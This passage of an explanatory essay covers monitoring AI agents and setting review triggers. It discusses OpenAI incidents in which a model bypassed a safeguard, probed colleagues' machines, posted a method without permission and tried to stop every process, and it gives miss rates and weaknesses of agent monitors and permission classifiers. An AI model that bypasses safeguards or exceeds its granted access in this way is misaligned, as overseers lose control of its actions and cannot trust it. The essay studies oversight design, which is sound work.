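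In another task, the model bypassed a safeguard while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions. OpenAI concluded that a series of steps can lead to an outcome nobody would approve, even if each step looks acceptable. The travel agent's two tickets are an example of the same problem, which is a reason to check sequences of actions as well as single ones.

OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring it for limited use, the company built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to retain its instructions better during long runs, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that checks the trajectory as it grows for signs that the model is getting around a user's instructions or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false.

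To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged all the missed cases to be low severity. In one, the model explored its user's other running machines without a good reason, and tried but failed to get into other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

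OpenAI gives no numbers for these results, such as the share of cases caught or the false-alarm rate. The model may have behaved differently in the replays, which makes the comparison less exact. More importantly, the test used the same kinds of incident that had led OpenAI to build the monitor, so it could not show how the monitor handles an unfamiliar strategy. The evidence from actual use is somewhat better. Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious case of the model getting round its safeguards.

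The monitor is designed to detect broken boundaries, not novelty itself, so it should flag the public posting but not PowerCool. It would probably not flag the travel agent's separate tickets either, because they break no instruction. An organisation that wants to know about such strategies needs a separate trigger.

### Is monitoring enough?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in the newsletter thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the details. But he rejects monitoring as a medium- or long-term solution for a model that keeps trying to get round its restrictions. He thinks the new safeguards mostly catch the attempts without removing the motive behind them. He also asks how OpenAI will catch behaviour that nobody has anticipated, and why the earlier system detected the incidents only after they had happened.

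OpenAI's account contains a partial answer to Mowshowitz, although OpenAI published it before he wrote. Monitoring was only one of the changes OpenAI made. It had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them behaving as intended for longer. It also reports that when a model improved on the tests built from real incidents, it behaved more safely in actual use.

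Mowshowitz doubts that forgetting was the real problem. Forgetting could explain the contest incident, where the model had conflicting instructions about where to post and may have lost track of which took priority. The other incident is hard to explain that way, because the model stated in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was getting round the safeguard. OpenAI reports only how well the safeguards caught such attempts. The most useful missing figure is how often the model made them before and after the training. If they became rare, OpenAI's case would be much stronger.

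OpenAI's approach to behaviour that nobody has anticipated is to begin with limited use, watch closely and be ready to pause, so some surprises will happen once before anyone can prepare for them. That is tolerable when the surprise is an early posting of a training method, but it would be much less so for an agent that controls a warehouse or a hospital's drug supply, where the first occurrence could injure someone.

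Gradual release also works only if people notice the surprises. OpenAI's model made this easier by openly describing what it was doing, and Mowshowitz thinks developers have been lucky that models give such clear warnings. Williams and colleagues see a similar risk for their own audits, since future models' reasoning may be harder to read, or the models may learn to hide their intentions. A monitor would then have to rely on the agent's actions alone, and these can look entirely routine, as Claude's verdict on the version history showed.

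## Having the agent ask for review itself

An outside monitor has to infer from an agent's actions what the agent may already represent internally, such as the alternatives it considered and how uncertain it was. An organisation could instead have the agent recognise when it is about to do something unfamiliar and ask a person. The travel agent, for example, would supply the missing change request by stopping before it buys its first pair of separate tickets and asking whether the company accepts them.

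Several researchers have worked out mathematically when having an agent ask for review can succeed, but only for idealised agents designed to ask. Evidence about real agents is newer, and there is much less of it.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Most learning algorithms improve by trying actions and seeing what happens, which works only if they can recover from every mistake. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent whose mistakes may be irreversible. At each step, the agent observes a situation and either picks an action itself or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never learns how risky its own actions were, so the mentor's answers are its only feedback.

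Each action has a payoff, μ, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error. The agent's chance of getting through all *T* steps is the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

An average would hide the danger, because tiny risks add up over many steps, as with the self-driving car on the coastal road.

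The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want the regret to approach zero as the planned run gets longer, and they want the same for the share of steps on which the agent asks for help. An agent that asked at every step would have no regret, but it would save the mentor no work.

The agent can learn from an answer only if it can apply it in other situations. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume "local generalization", meaning that what the mentor did in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. If the agent is in situation *x* and copies the mentor's action from an earlier situation *x′*, the added risk is at most a constant *L* times the distance between *x* and *x′*.

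### Why a few questions are not enough in general

Even with this assumption, the first result is discouraging, because an algorithm's worst-case regret approaches 1 if its rate of asking falls towards zero. This means that in some environments the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor is certain to avoid one.

In an invented example, an agent at a plant reads a gauge that shows a number between 0 and 1, then opens valve A or valve B. The scale has 10,000 narrow bands, and knowing the right valve for one band doesn't help predict the right valve for the next. Opening the wrong valve is harmless at the edges of a band and most dangerous in the middle, where it causes a catastrophe one time in 20,000. The mentor knows the right valve for every band.

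Suppose the agent works for a million steps, with readings spread evenly over the scale, and asks 1,000 questions, each in a different band. It has to guess in the other 9,000 bands, so it guesses on about 900,000 steps and opens the wrong valve on about 450,000 of them. Opening a wrong valve carries an average catastrophe risk of one in 40,000, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−450,000/40,000), or one in 77,000. Local generalization keeps the risk from each mistake small but doesn't limit how many mistakes the agent makes.

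At this plant, 10,000 well-placed questions would have been enough, but the theorem is about the worst case. For any schedule in which questions become less frequent over time, there is a plant with many more bands than questions.

### When the mentor's policy is learnable

The mentor in that example follows 10,000 unrelated rules. Suppose instead that the mentor opens valve A below some cut-off and valve B above it. If the mentor chooses A at 0.42 and B at 0.45, the agent can infer the mentor's choice for any value below 0.42 or above 0.45, and each further answer between them narrows the gap.

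Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can succeed if it knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and if that class is learnable in one of two standard senses:

- **The class has a finite VC dimension.** This is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. It is 1 for a single cut-off, because no cut-off gives B at a low reading and A at a higher one. The situations must also not be too concentrated, or an adversary could keep choosing readings inside the remaining gap.
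- **The class has a finite Littlestone dimension.** This is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner, even if the learner hears the right answer every time. The situations can then come in any order.

The first part of their algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, occasionally asks the mentor at random, and lowers the weight of policies that gave the wrong answer. This keeps mistakes rare. The second part looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor took the action the agent now proposes. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. This limits the harm from each remaining mistake, so the regret and the rate of asking both approach zero.

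The second part would suit strategy review because it depends on the action as well as the situation. If the mentor has never bought two unrelated tickets for one journey, the travel agent has no earlier case to match and must ask, even if the journey is ordinary.

### Choices that affect what comes next

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations, so it leaves out the harm an agent can do by steering itself into a worse position. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes this limitation. In its simplest example, one first choice leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent without help cannot tell which is which.

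The mentor and the agent start from the same place and are compared on total reward, so a wrong first choice counts against the agent at every later step. Some earlier research compared the two only from wherever the agent had ended up. By that standard, an agent stuck in a bad place does perfectly, because nobody could do better there.

The proof first shows that a learner that works when given the right answer at every step still works when given it only at random steps. It then adds the rule of asking in unfamiliar situations, which brings the total risk of catastrophe close to zero. Finally, it shows that a learner with so little risk also earns almost as much reward as the mentor, because it rarely ends up in situations that the mentor would have avoided. If the agent's extra risk, added up over a run of *T* steps, is at most *R*, it loses at most (*T* + 1) × *R* in reward. With rewards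 between 0 and 1 per step, a total extra risk of 0.001 over 10,000 steps reduces reward by at most about 10 out of a possible 10,000.

However, the rate of asking falls very slowly. If it takes *n* numbers to describe a situation, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question shrinks roughly in proportion to *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the share after a million steps is about 3% when *n* is 1, but 53% when *n* is 10. With *n* at 10, the agent would need 10²² steps to reach 10%. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that an initial set of records could greatly reduce the number of questions.

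The proof also assumes that the agent observes its situation completely, that the mentor is always there to answer, and that the agent can measure perfectly how similar two situations are. The last assumption would require a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two X-rays, one showing a 3 mm spot and the other a 3.1 mm spot. The cancer risk is probably similar, but if it rose abruptly above 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would be misleading. Similarly, a measure based on prices and departure times would make two separate tickets look much like a single one.

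### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that does not need a measure of similarity. The agent keeps a list of possible models of the world and updates the probability of each as it observes more. It then selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold, β. It picks the plan whose worst-case expected reward across those models is highest.

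Suppose the travel agent assigns 70% probability to a model in which missed connections hardly matter, and 26% to one in which they strand travellers. Two separate tickets are worth 0.9 under the first model and 0.2 under the second, while a single ticket is worth 0.7 under both. With β at 60%, the agent considers only the first model and buys two tickets. With β at 95%, it considers both models, compares the worst cases (0.2 for two tickets and 0.7 for one), and buys a single ticket.

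To decide whether to ask, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and estimates how well the mentor would do. The mentor chooses the action if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking approaches zero. They also prove that, if β is high enough, the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, unless the mentor chooses the action that causes it. Nobody has to describe the event or know that it is bad. For each such event, the agent's list includes a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before the event can contradict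 this model. As long as the agent takes the model into account, any plan that would immediately cause the event has a worst-case value of zero.

The level of pessimism, β, may have to be extremely high. The probability of failure is at most (1 − β)/*w*, where *w* is the initial probability of the model that predicts zero reward after the event. If *w* is one in a million, β has to be at least 99.999999% to guarantee a failure probability of at most 1%. Cohen and Hutter say that a period of work led by the mentor could raise the initial probabilities and so lower the β required.

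A pessimistic agent is also of limited help to a reviewer. If a familiar plan has an acceptable worst case, the agent follows it without mentioning the alternative, so the company might never hear of a cheaper strategy that it would have approved. The agent can also develop a new pattern of behavior from choices that each have a precedent. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a coin, but heads earns twice as much. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

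The proofs assume that the agent's lists include the true model of the world and the mentor's actual policy, and that the real rewards never drop to zero. A program must also be able to recognise the event within set limits on computing time and memory. The performance results hold only in the long run and do not limit how many questions the agent asks along the way. Running the agent exactly would take too much computation unless its lists of models were very simple.

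### Staying close to an imitation

Developers often try to prevent unwanted behaviour by penalising an agent for moving away from a trusted policy, usually measured by KL divergence. For language models, the trusted policy is normally a network trained to predict what people write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to such an imitator may offer little protection in new situations.

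One reason is that an agent can be close to the imitator without being close to the human it imitates. Suppose a human booker never buys separate tickets, but the imitator has data on too few bookings to rule them out and gives them a probability of 1%. The human's KL divergence from the imitator is only about 0.01 bits. An agent that buys separate tickets 1% of the time matches the imitator exactly, so its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the human is infinite because it sometimes does something the human never would.

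The larger problem arises when something happens for the first time, such as the first booking in a new currency. The human might behave as usual until that moment and then do whatever earns the most reward. Every past booking fits this hypothesis, so a careful imitator cannot rule it out. If the imitator gives it a probability of one in 1,000, an agent can adopt this behaviour after the event with a total divergence from the imitator of at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. This bound stays the same however many actions follow, so a limit of 11 bits on the whole run would not prevent any of them.

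In the general theorem, the cost depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that can describe the event and the agent's goal, and does not depend on how safely the human behaves. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. The simplest one still to come becomes more complex only extremely slowly as the data grows.

The argument assumes a very capable agent, a goal that becomes harmful when the agent pursues it almost perfectly, and an ideal imitator that considers every hypothesis a computer can represent and favours simple ones. To see whether anything similar happens in a real system, Cohen and colleagues trained Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model, with reinforcement learning. The agent exploited the original model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviours. They describe the results as bad but not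 catastrophic, and note that the experiment didn't test the argument's claim that policies with nearly the maximum reward have short descriptions.

Comparing the agent with a stored copy of the approved policy avoids the first problem, because the stored copy is the policy that people reviewed, not an imitation of it. But nobody has checked what the stored policy would do in a situation the reviewers never tested, either.

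Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with one that asks for help when it is uncertain what the human would do. In theory, this closes the gap the agent exploits. The ideal version again requires too much computation to run, so they could not test it.

### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides some of the best evidence about how often a real agent asks for clarification. It analyzes about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude asked more often as tasks became more complex, and its questions increased faster than users' interruptions. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

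Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). Another 11% were requests for approval before an action. These are the closest to what a strategy reviewer needs. Most of the other common reasons were practical, such as gathering test results (21%) or requesting missing passwords and access (12%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%).

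An agent's own questions become more important as users check less. New users let Claude work without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

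The study does not show whether Claude asked at the right moments. Anthropic cautions that some questions may have been unnecessary and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may have affected the counts. Claude itself classified the sessions. The study also does not report how often Claude adopted an unfamiliar approach without asking, which is important for a reviewer to know. The questions went to whoever was using the agent, and that person may not have been qualified to answer them. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, so newer models may behave differently.

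### Making an agent record changes to its plan

An organisation can also require an agent to stop and check itself at set points. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built such a system around Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for research tasks. It keeps a record of unresolved questions and of material adjustments to the plan, and it calls for three kinds of review:

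- **Ambiguity review.** After reading a plan that it intends to carry out, the agent checks whether the plan leaves an important choice open. If so, it asks the user before doing any work that depends on the answer.
- **Adjustment review.** Before ending its response, the agent compares what it did with the original plan. A failed tool triggers this review, as does an important ambiguity or material adjustment that the agent has recorded.
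- **Result review.** The agent checks whether the evidence supports its conclusions. The triggers are carrying out a plan, recording a limitation of the results, or reaching a set amount of work, by default ten tool calls or five minutes.

For the second and third reviews, the agent must examine the code and execution records instead of relying on its own summary. Separate software groups related evidence to help it. The agent then continues, corrects the work, asks the user, or qualifies its conclusion.

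In one test, Codex had to compare a new search method with saved results from a random search on 24 problems. A permission error stopped the program from running the problems in parallel, so Codex ran them one after another, which also changed how the program generated random numbers. Without the review system, Codex mentioned the switch but reported that the settings were the same. With the system, it found the difference, told the user, restored the original method and ran the experiment again. The new search method still did better in this fair comparison.

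In another test, adding 80 training samples raised a classifier's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.0%. Without the system, Codex adopted the change. With it, Codex found that eight of the samples came from the data used to measure accuracy and kept the original version.

With the system, Codex disclosed the main problem in all five test tasks. Without it, Codex missed the problem in four tasks, and in the fifth it made an important choice and explained it only afterwards. This is encouraging, but Sun and colleagues based the tasks on known problems and ran each one only once with the system and once without. Every task contained a problem, so the tests give no false-alarm rate. Only the search experiment involved an unplanned change of method.

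In that experiment, the permission error was enough to trigger a review. When an agent finds a method it prefers, there may be no error, so the adjustment review depends on the agent recording the change. The limit of ten calls or five minutes is a useful backstop, but it triggers a review of the results, which may not reveal that the method changed. The adjustment review also comes at the end of a response, which is early enough for an experiment the agent can repeat but too late to stop it from buying a ticket.

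### Confident mistakes

Sun and colleagues also tested how well language models recognise decisions that a user should hear about. The models read records of other agents' work rather than reporting on their own, but an agent reviewing its own work has to make the same judgement. The table shows how well the models did, with help from the evidence software, on 100 real coding sessions, half of which contained such a decision.

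| Monitor | Flagged when disclosure was needed | Flagged when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna caught nearly all the decisions by flagging almost every session, while the other two monitors missed more than 40% of them. In a separate test, the monitors had to identify and explain the decision in each of 100 sessions. They failed in 55 to 66 sessions, depending on the monitor and on which model graded the answers. In every failure, the text they received contained the relevant evidence, but they did not recognise its importance, so more information would not have been enough.

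An agent that asks only when it is uncertain has the same weakness. The travel agent might be 99% sure that two separate tickets satisfy a request for the cheapest trip, and it would be right about the request. Better estimates of its own uncertainty wouldn't make it ask, because it isn't uncertain about anything it was told to consider. It would be better for the agent to check whether a person has approved this way of doing the task. Comparing its strategy with the approved baseline can show this, provided the agent describes the strategy accurately enough.

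Recognising a problem does not guarantee that the agent will ask, either. OpenAI's long-running model stated that it was getting round a safeguard, then carried on. In the theoretical models, the agent asks whenever the algorithm tells it to, but in a trained network asking is a learned behaviour that the reward can distort. An agent rewarded for finishing without help may learn to ask less, while Cursor's agent learned to ask needless questions. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how reliably an agent reports new strategies.

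Self-reporting is still worth having as an extra trigger, as long as nobody treats the lack of a request for review as proof that nothing has changed. Suppose the agent reports 60% of the new strategies that need review, and an outside detector also catches 60%. If their misses are unrelated, only 16% get past both. If both miss the same strategies, as could easily happen with separate tickets, 40% get past both and the agent's reports add nothing.

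## Setting the trigger to fit the reviewers' time

An organisation may have several ways to spot a new strategy, such as the agent's own requests for review, a measure of distance from the approved policy and a language model that reads trajectories. If any one of them can send a case to a person, fewer new strategies are missed, but each detector adds false alarms. The organisation has to work out how many alarms its reviewers have time to check.

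Detectors can also work in sequence, so that the second checks only what the first has flagged and a person sees only what both have flagged. This cuts false alarms, but the second detector also misses some real cases that the first caught.

### A quick filter and a careful one

Claude Code used to ask its user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced an "auto mode", in which a classifier makes many of these decisions instead, and in August it made this the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes its two stages:

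1. A language model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, including the one it now proposes, and answers yes or no without giving reasons. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
2. If the answer is to block, the model reads the same text again and reasons step by step before it decides.

The careful second reading takes more work, but only a small share of actions need it. Anthropic measured the errors on three datasets.

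| | False-alarm rate (10,000 actions by Anthropic's staff's agents) | Miss rate (52 real dangerous actions) | Miss rate (1,000 artificial attempts to leak data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also dismissed about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

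The miss rates for real actions are uncertain because the sample had only 52 of them. Nine misses would give a rate of 17%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. It leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch.

Error rates also depend heavily on the tasks the agent is given. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 ambiguous requests, such as cancelling an old computing job when several jobs had similar names. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Among the actions the classifier examined, its miss rate was 70% and its false-alarm rate was 32%. Ji and colleagues chose these tasks to be difficult, so their figures don't contradict Anthropic's.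 But an organisation that assumed the published rates of 0.4% and 17% would hold for its own agent could be badly wrong about both.

Anthropic has since improved the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands in a test, a miss rate of 11%. In a separate exercise with artificial attacks, changes reduced its miss rate from 12% to 7%.

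All these tests involve dangerous and unauthorised actions, so they don't show how well the classifier would catch a new strategy such as the travel agent's separate tickets. The March figures still help show how a second stage affects the reviewers' workload.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 cases a day, of which 10 are material changes and 9,990 are acceptable, and that a trigger for new strategies had the same error rates as Anthropic's classifier. The first stage alone would flag 8.5% of the acceptable cases, or about 849, along with 93.4% of the material ones. The table compares using the first stage alone with using both stages, assuming each review takes 15 minutes and each person reviews for seven hours a day.

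| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable cases flagged | 849 | 40 |
| Material cases flagged | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Total alarms | 858 | 48 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 1% | 17% |
| Material cases missed | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Review time | 215 hours | 12 hours |
| Reviewers needed | 31 | 2 |

The second stage reduces the number of reviewers needed by 29 but misses about one more case a day. The staffing figures are for what would happen if a person had to look at every alarm. Claude Code instead sends most blocked actions back to the agent, which looks for another way to do the task, and turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

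Even with both stages, five alarms out of six are false, because acceptable cases outnumber material ones by almost a thousand to one. If only one case a day were material, the trigger would still raise about 41 alarms a day, and just 2% of them would be correct. With 100 material cases a day, about two-thirds of the alarms would be correct. To judge a trigger, an organisation therefore needs both its error rates and a rough idea of how often the agent makes a material change. It could estimate that frequency by having someone review a random sample of cases.

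Adding a second detector that looks for something different can work better than making the first one more sensitive. Suppose the organisation adds a detector with the same error rates, 0.4% and 17%, and reviews a case if either detector flags it. If their errors are unrelated, the two together miss 0.3 material cases a day and raise about 90 alarms, enough work for four reviewers. The sensitive first stage misses more material cases and needs 31 reviewers. As with the agent's own reports, the benefit disappears if both detectors overlook the same strategies.

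The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as a case. If an agent takes 100 actions in a session and each has an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, about a third of acceptable sessions will contain at least one. The payroll company Gusto, which uses auto mode, told Anthropic that the classifier blocks something in about 10% of its sessions. A trigger applied to whole bookings or whole trajectories has fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

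### The queue

Two reviewers who each work seven hours a day and average 15 minutes per case can handle 56 cases a day. That is enough time overall for 48 alarms a day, but some cases will still have to wait because alarms arrive at uneven intervals and some reviews take much longer than others.

The simplest model of a queue gives the mean time from an alarm to the end of its review as

1 / (capacity − arrivals).

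With 48 alarms a day, the delay is 1/(56 − 48), or an eighth of a working day, about 53 minutes. With 54 alarms, it is 1/(56 − 54), or half a working day, about three and a half hours. Increasing the number of alarms by an eighth therefore quadruples the delay. At 55 alarms a day the delay reaches a full working day, and at 56 the queue grows without limit.

The formula assumes that alarms arrive at random at a steady average rate and that review times vary widely, following an exponential distribution. It also assumes that reviewers take cases in order from a single line. It counts only working hours and treats two reviewers as one person who works twice as fast. A model with two separate reviewers gives similar delays of 57 minutes and 3.6 hours. If every review took the same time, both delays would be roughly half as long, but the second would still be more than three times the first.

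The assumption that cases arrive at random is more doubtful. If a retrained agent adopts a new strategy, hundreds of tasks may set off the trigger within an hour. An agent that works through the night will also leave many cases waiting in the morning. Both patterns make delays longer than the formula predicts.

Some cases also take much longer than the average. In this model, the chance that a case takes longer than *t* working days is e^(−(capacity − arrivals) × *t*). Fewer than one case in 2,000 takes more than a working day when there are 48 alarms a day, but about one in seven does when there are 54. An organisation should therefore plan for perhaps 45 alarms a day, or 80% of what its two reviewers can handle. If about eight of those are correct, that leaves room for 37 false alarms among 9,990 acceptable cases, a false-alarm rate of at most 0.37%.

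### Seven alarms a day at OpenAI

OpenAI has set its trigger to send very few cases to human reviewers. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports figures the company released in March 2026. Over five months, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking read tens of millions of trajectories from coding agents used by OpenAI's staff. It gave each suspicious case a category and a severity level. About 1,000 conversations reached the moderate level and went to human reviewers, and no real conversation reached the highest level.

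The 1,000 cases work out to about seven a day, or at most one in 10,000 trajectories. At 15 minutes each, one person could review a day's cases in under two hours, although a security investigation may well take longer. Many of the cases came from staff deliberately testing the monitor, so the ordinary load was lower. A false-alarm rate of 0.4% per trajectory would have produced at least 40,000 alarms over the same period.

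Such a low number could mean that the monitor is accurate or that it misses a lot. OpenAI told Tarre's readers little to settle this, because it cannot yet confidently measure the miss rate on real work. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, and some they had not. But employees can report only what they notice, and they are unlikely to notice a new strategy that produces good results.

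This monitor examined sessions within 30 minutes after they ended, so it could not pause the agent before it acted. It looked for behavior that conflicted with the user's intentions or the company's rules. If it also had to report every unfamiliar approach, OpenAI's reviewers might have a much longer queue.

### What plant operators can handle

Operators at chemical plants and power stations have had too many alarms for decades. The main guides to the problem are the American standard ISA-18.2 and *Alarm Systems* (2024) from EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), which draws on both, sets a target of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes, because an operator needs around ten minutes to assess the situation, correct it and see the process recover. It rates about two alarms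 in that time as sub-optimal and more than two as poor.

*Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), a paper by Siemens, which sells control systems, gives the ISA-18.2 figures for alarms per hour. An average of six is very likely to be acceptable, and 12 is the most an operator can manage. Siemens adds that many control rooms average one alarm a minute.

The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's recommended average of 144 alarms a day with actual averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. It also describes the gas plant at Longford in Australia, where explosions killed two people in 1998. Operators there received 300 to 400 alarms a day, which they routinely ignored, and 8,500 during one incident. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes how staff at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales faced a barrage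 of alarms for five hours before the 1994 explosion.

In the invented example, each of the two reviewers would get about 3.4 alarms an hour with both stages of the filter and 61 an hour with the first stage alone. The higher rate is roughly the one a minute that Siemens describes. The lower rate is well within the plant limit, but that limit is probably too high for reviewing an agent. HSE recommends that every plant alarm have a defined response. A reviewer seeing a strategy for the first time has no such response and may need to read a long trajectory to understand what happened. If a review takes 15 minutes, four alarms an hour would take up all of a reviewer's time.

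Some remedies from plants would work for agents with little change. A few badly set alarms often cause most of the trouble. The Energy Institute describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms produced 85% of all alarm activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. Staff removed a quarter of the alarms and changed another 15%, which reduced the average alarm rate by 26%.

An agent's equivalent of a repeating alarm is a strategy it uses many times before anyone has reviewed it. If the travel agent tries to buy separate tickets for 40 trips in a morning, the reviewer should see one case with 40 examples. If the 48 daily alarms involved only 12 different strategies, grouping them this way would cut the workload by about three quarters. The grouping has to be careful, because two separate tickets with six hours between flights are much safer than two with 50 minutes, and a reviewer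 who sees only the first kind may approve both.

The IChemE Safety Centre also suggests testing a proposed alarm change against records from the past month or year. An organisation could do the same with stored trajectories before it adjusts a trigger. The test would show how many alarms the new setting would have raised, on which days they would have clustered, and whether any strategy that reviewers had rejected would have gone unflagged.

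### Outside approval of software changes

Some software companies send important changes to a change advisory board, a committee from outside the team making the change. DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams, examined this practice in 2019. *Streamlining change approval* reports that approval by an outside board or a senior manager was associated with slower delivery. DORA found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes.

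They also found support for the explanation that slow approval leads teams to save up their changes and release them in larger batches, which are harder to check and do more damage if they fail. DORA warns that organisations often respond to failures by adding more approvals, which lengthens the wait and makes the batches even larger. An organisation with a slow review queue for its agent could get into the same cycle if it bundled a month of new skills and retrained weights into one request.

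Surveys like this show correlation, so they cannot establish that the boards caused the slow delivery. A company with fragile old systems might deliver slowly and also insist on outside approval. Similarly, the lack of a link with failures does not establish that boards fail to prevent them. Companies may introduce boards where changes are riskiest, so a board could prevent some failures and still have an average failure rate.

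A British regulator's findings are consistent with DORA's, and the cause is just as uncertain. *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021), a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes the Financial Conduct Authority's review of technology changes at financial firms. Advisory boards had approved more than 90% of the major changes it reviewed from 2019, and some boards had never rejected one. Major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident. A board that has never rejected a change may add little, but a high approval rate doesn't prove this, since staff may drop or repair weak proposals before the board sees them.

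DORA recommends that a colleague who knows the work review each change, that automatic tests catch problems early, and that high-risk changes get closer scrutiny. Most of this advice suits AI agents, but a colleague reviewing software can usually ask the author what a change is for, and an agent's strategy may have no author who can answer. Software teams can also undo many of their mistakes within minutes, so the survey evidence is most relevant to changes that are easy to reverse and has little bearing on changes like the one that destroyed the plant at Flixborough.

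### What a slow review costs

If the agent has to wait for the reviewer, each alarm in the queue holds up a task. The average number of cases in a queue is the arrival rate multiplied by the mean time each case spends there. With 48 alarms a day, each spending an eighth of a day in the queue, six tasks are on hold on average. With 54 alarms a day and half a day each, the average is 27. Most of the delayed tasks are acceptable, because most of the alarms are false.

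Each alarm also delays the ones behind it. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, argue that organisations tend to overlook this effect and treat a human review as having a fixed price. In their example, raising the number of alarms from 48 to 49 a day increases the average number of tasks on hold from six to seven, which adds seven hours of waiting per day in total. The extra task waits about an hour, and the other six hours are added to the waits of other tasks in the queue. When reviewers already have 54 alarms a day, one more raises the average number of tasks on hold from 27 to 55.

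How much an idle agent delays a project depends on the work. Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, uses Claude Code to run research overnight for engineers to check in the morning. An agent that stopped at 1 a.m. to wait for approval would waste most of the night. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes than others, though this may be partly because the busiest programmers adopted it first.

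Delays can also hold back a discovery that other people could use. After OpenAI's long-running model posted PowerCool without permission, other entrants to the NanoGPT contest used the method in a series of records that, OpenAI reports, went from 3,030 training steps to 2,890. They built on it quickly, which suggests how much progress a long wait for internal review might have delayed.

The greatest danger is that users may stop submitting to review at all. Anthropic reports that, before auto mode became the default, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Gusto adopted auto mode because tired engineers were moving toward switching prompts off too. Bypassing a trigger quickly reduces its benefit. Suppose a strict trigger misses 6.6% of material cases and a more lenient one misses 17%. If the strict trigger is so annoying that users switch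 it off for 11% of the work, and nobody switches off the lenient one, both miss the same share overall. If users switch off the strict trigger for more of the work than that, it is less safe than the lenient one.

### The case for a tight trigger and the case for a loose one

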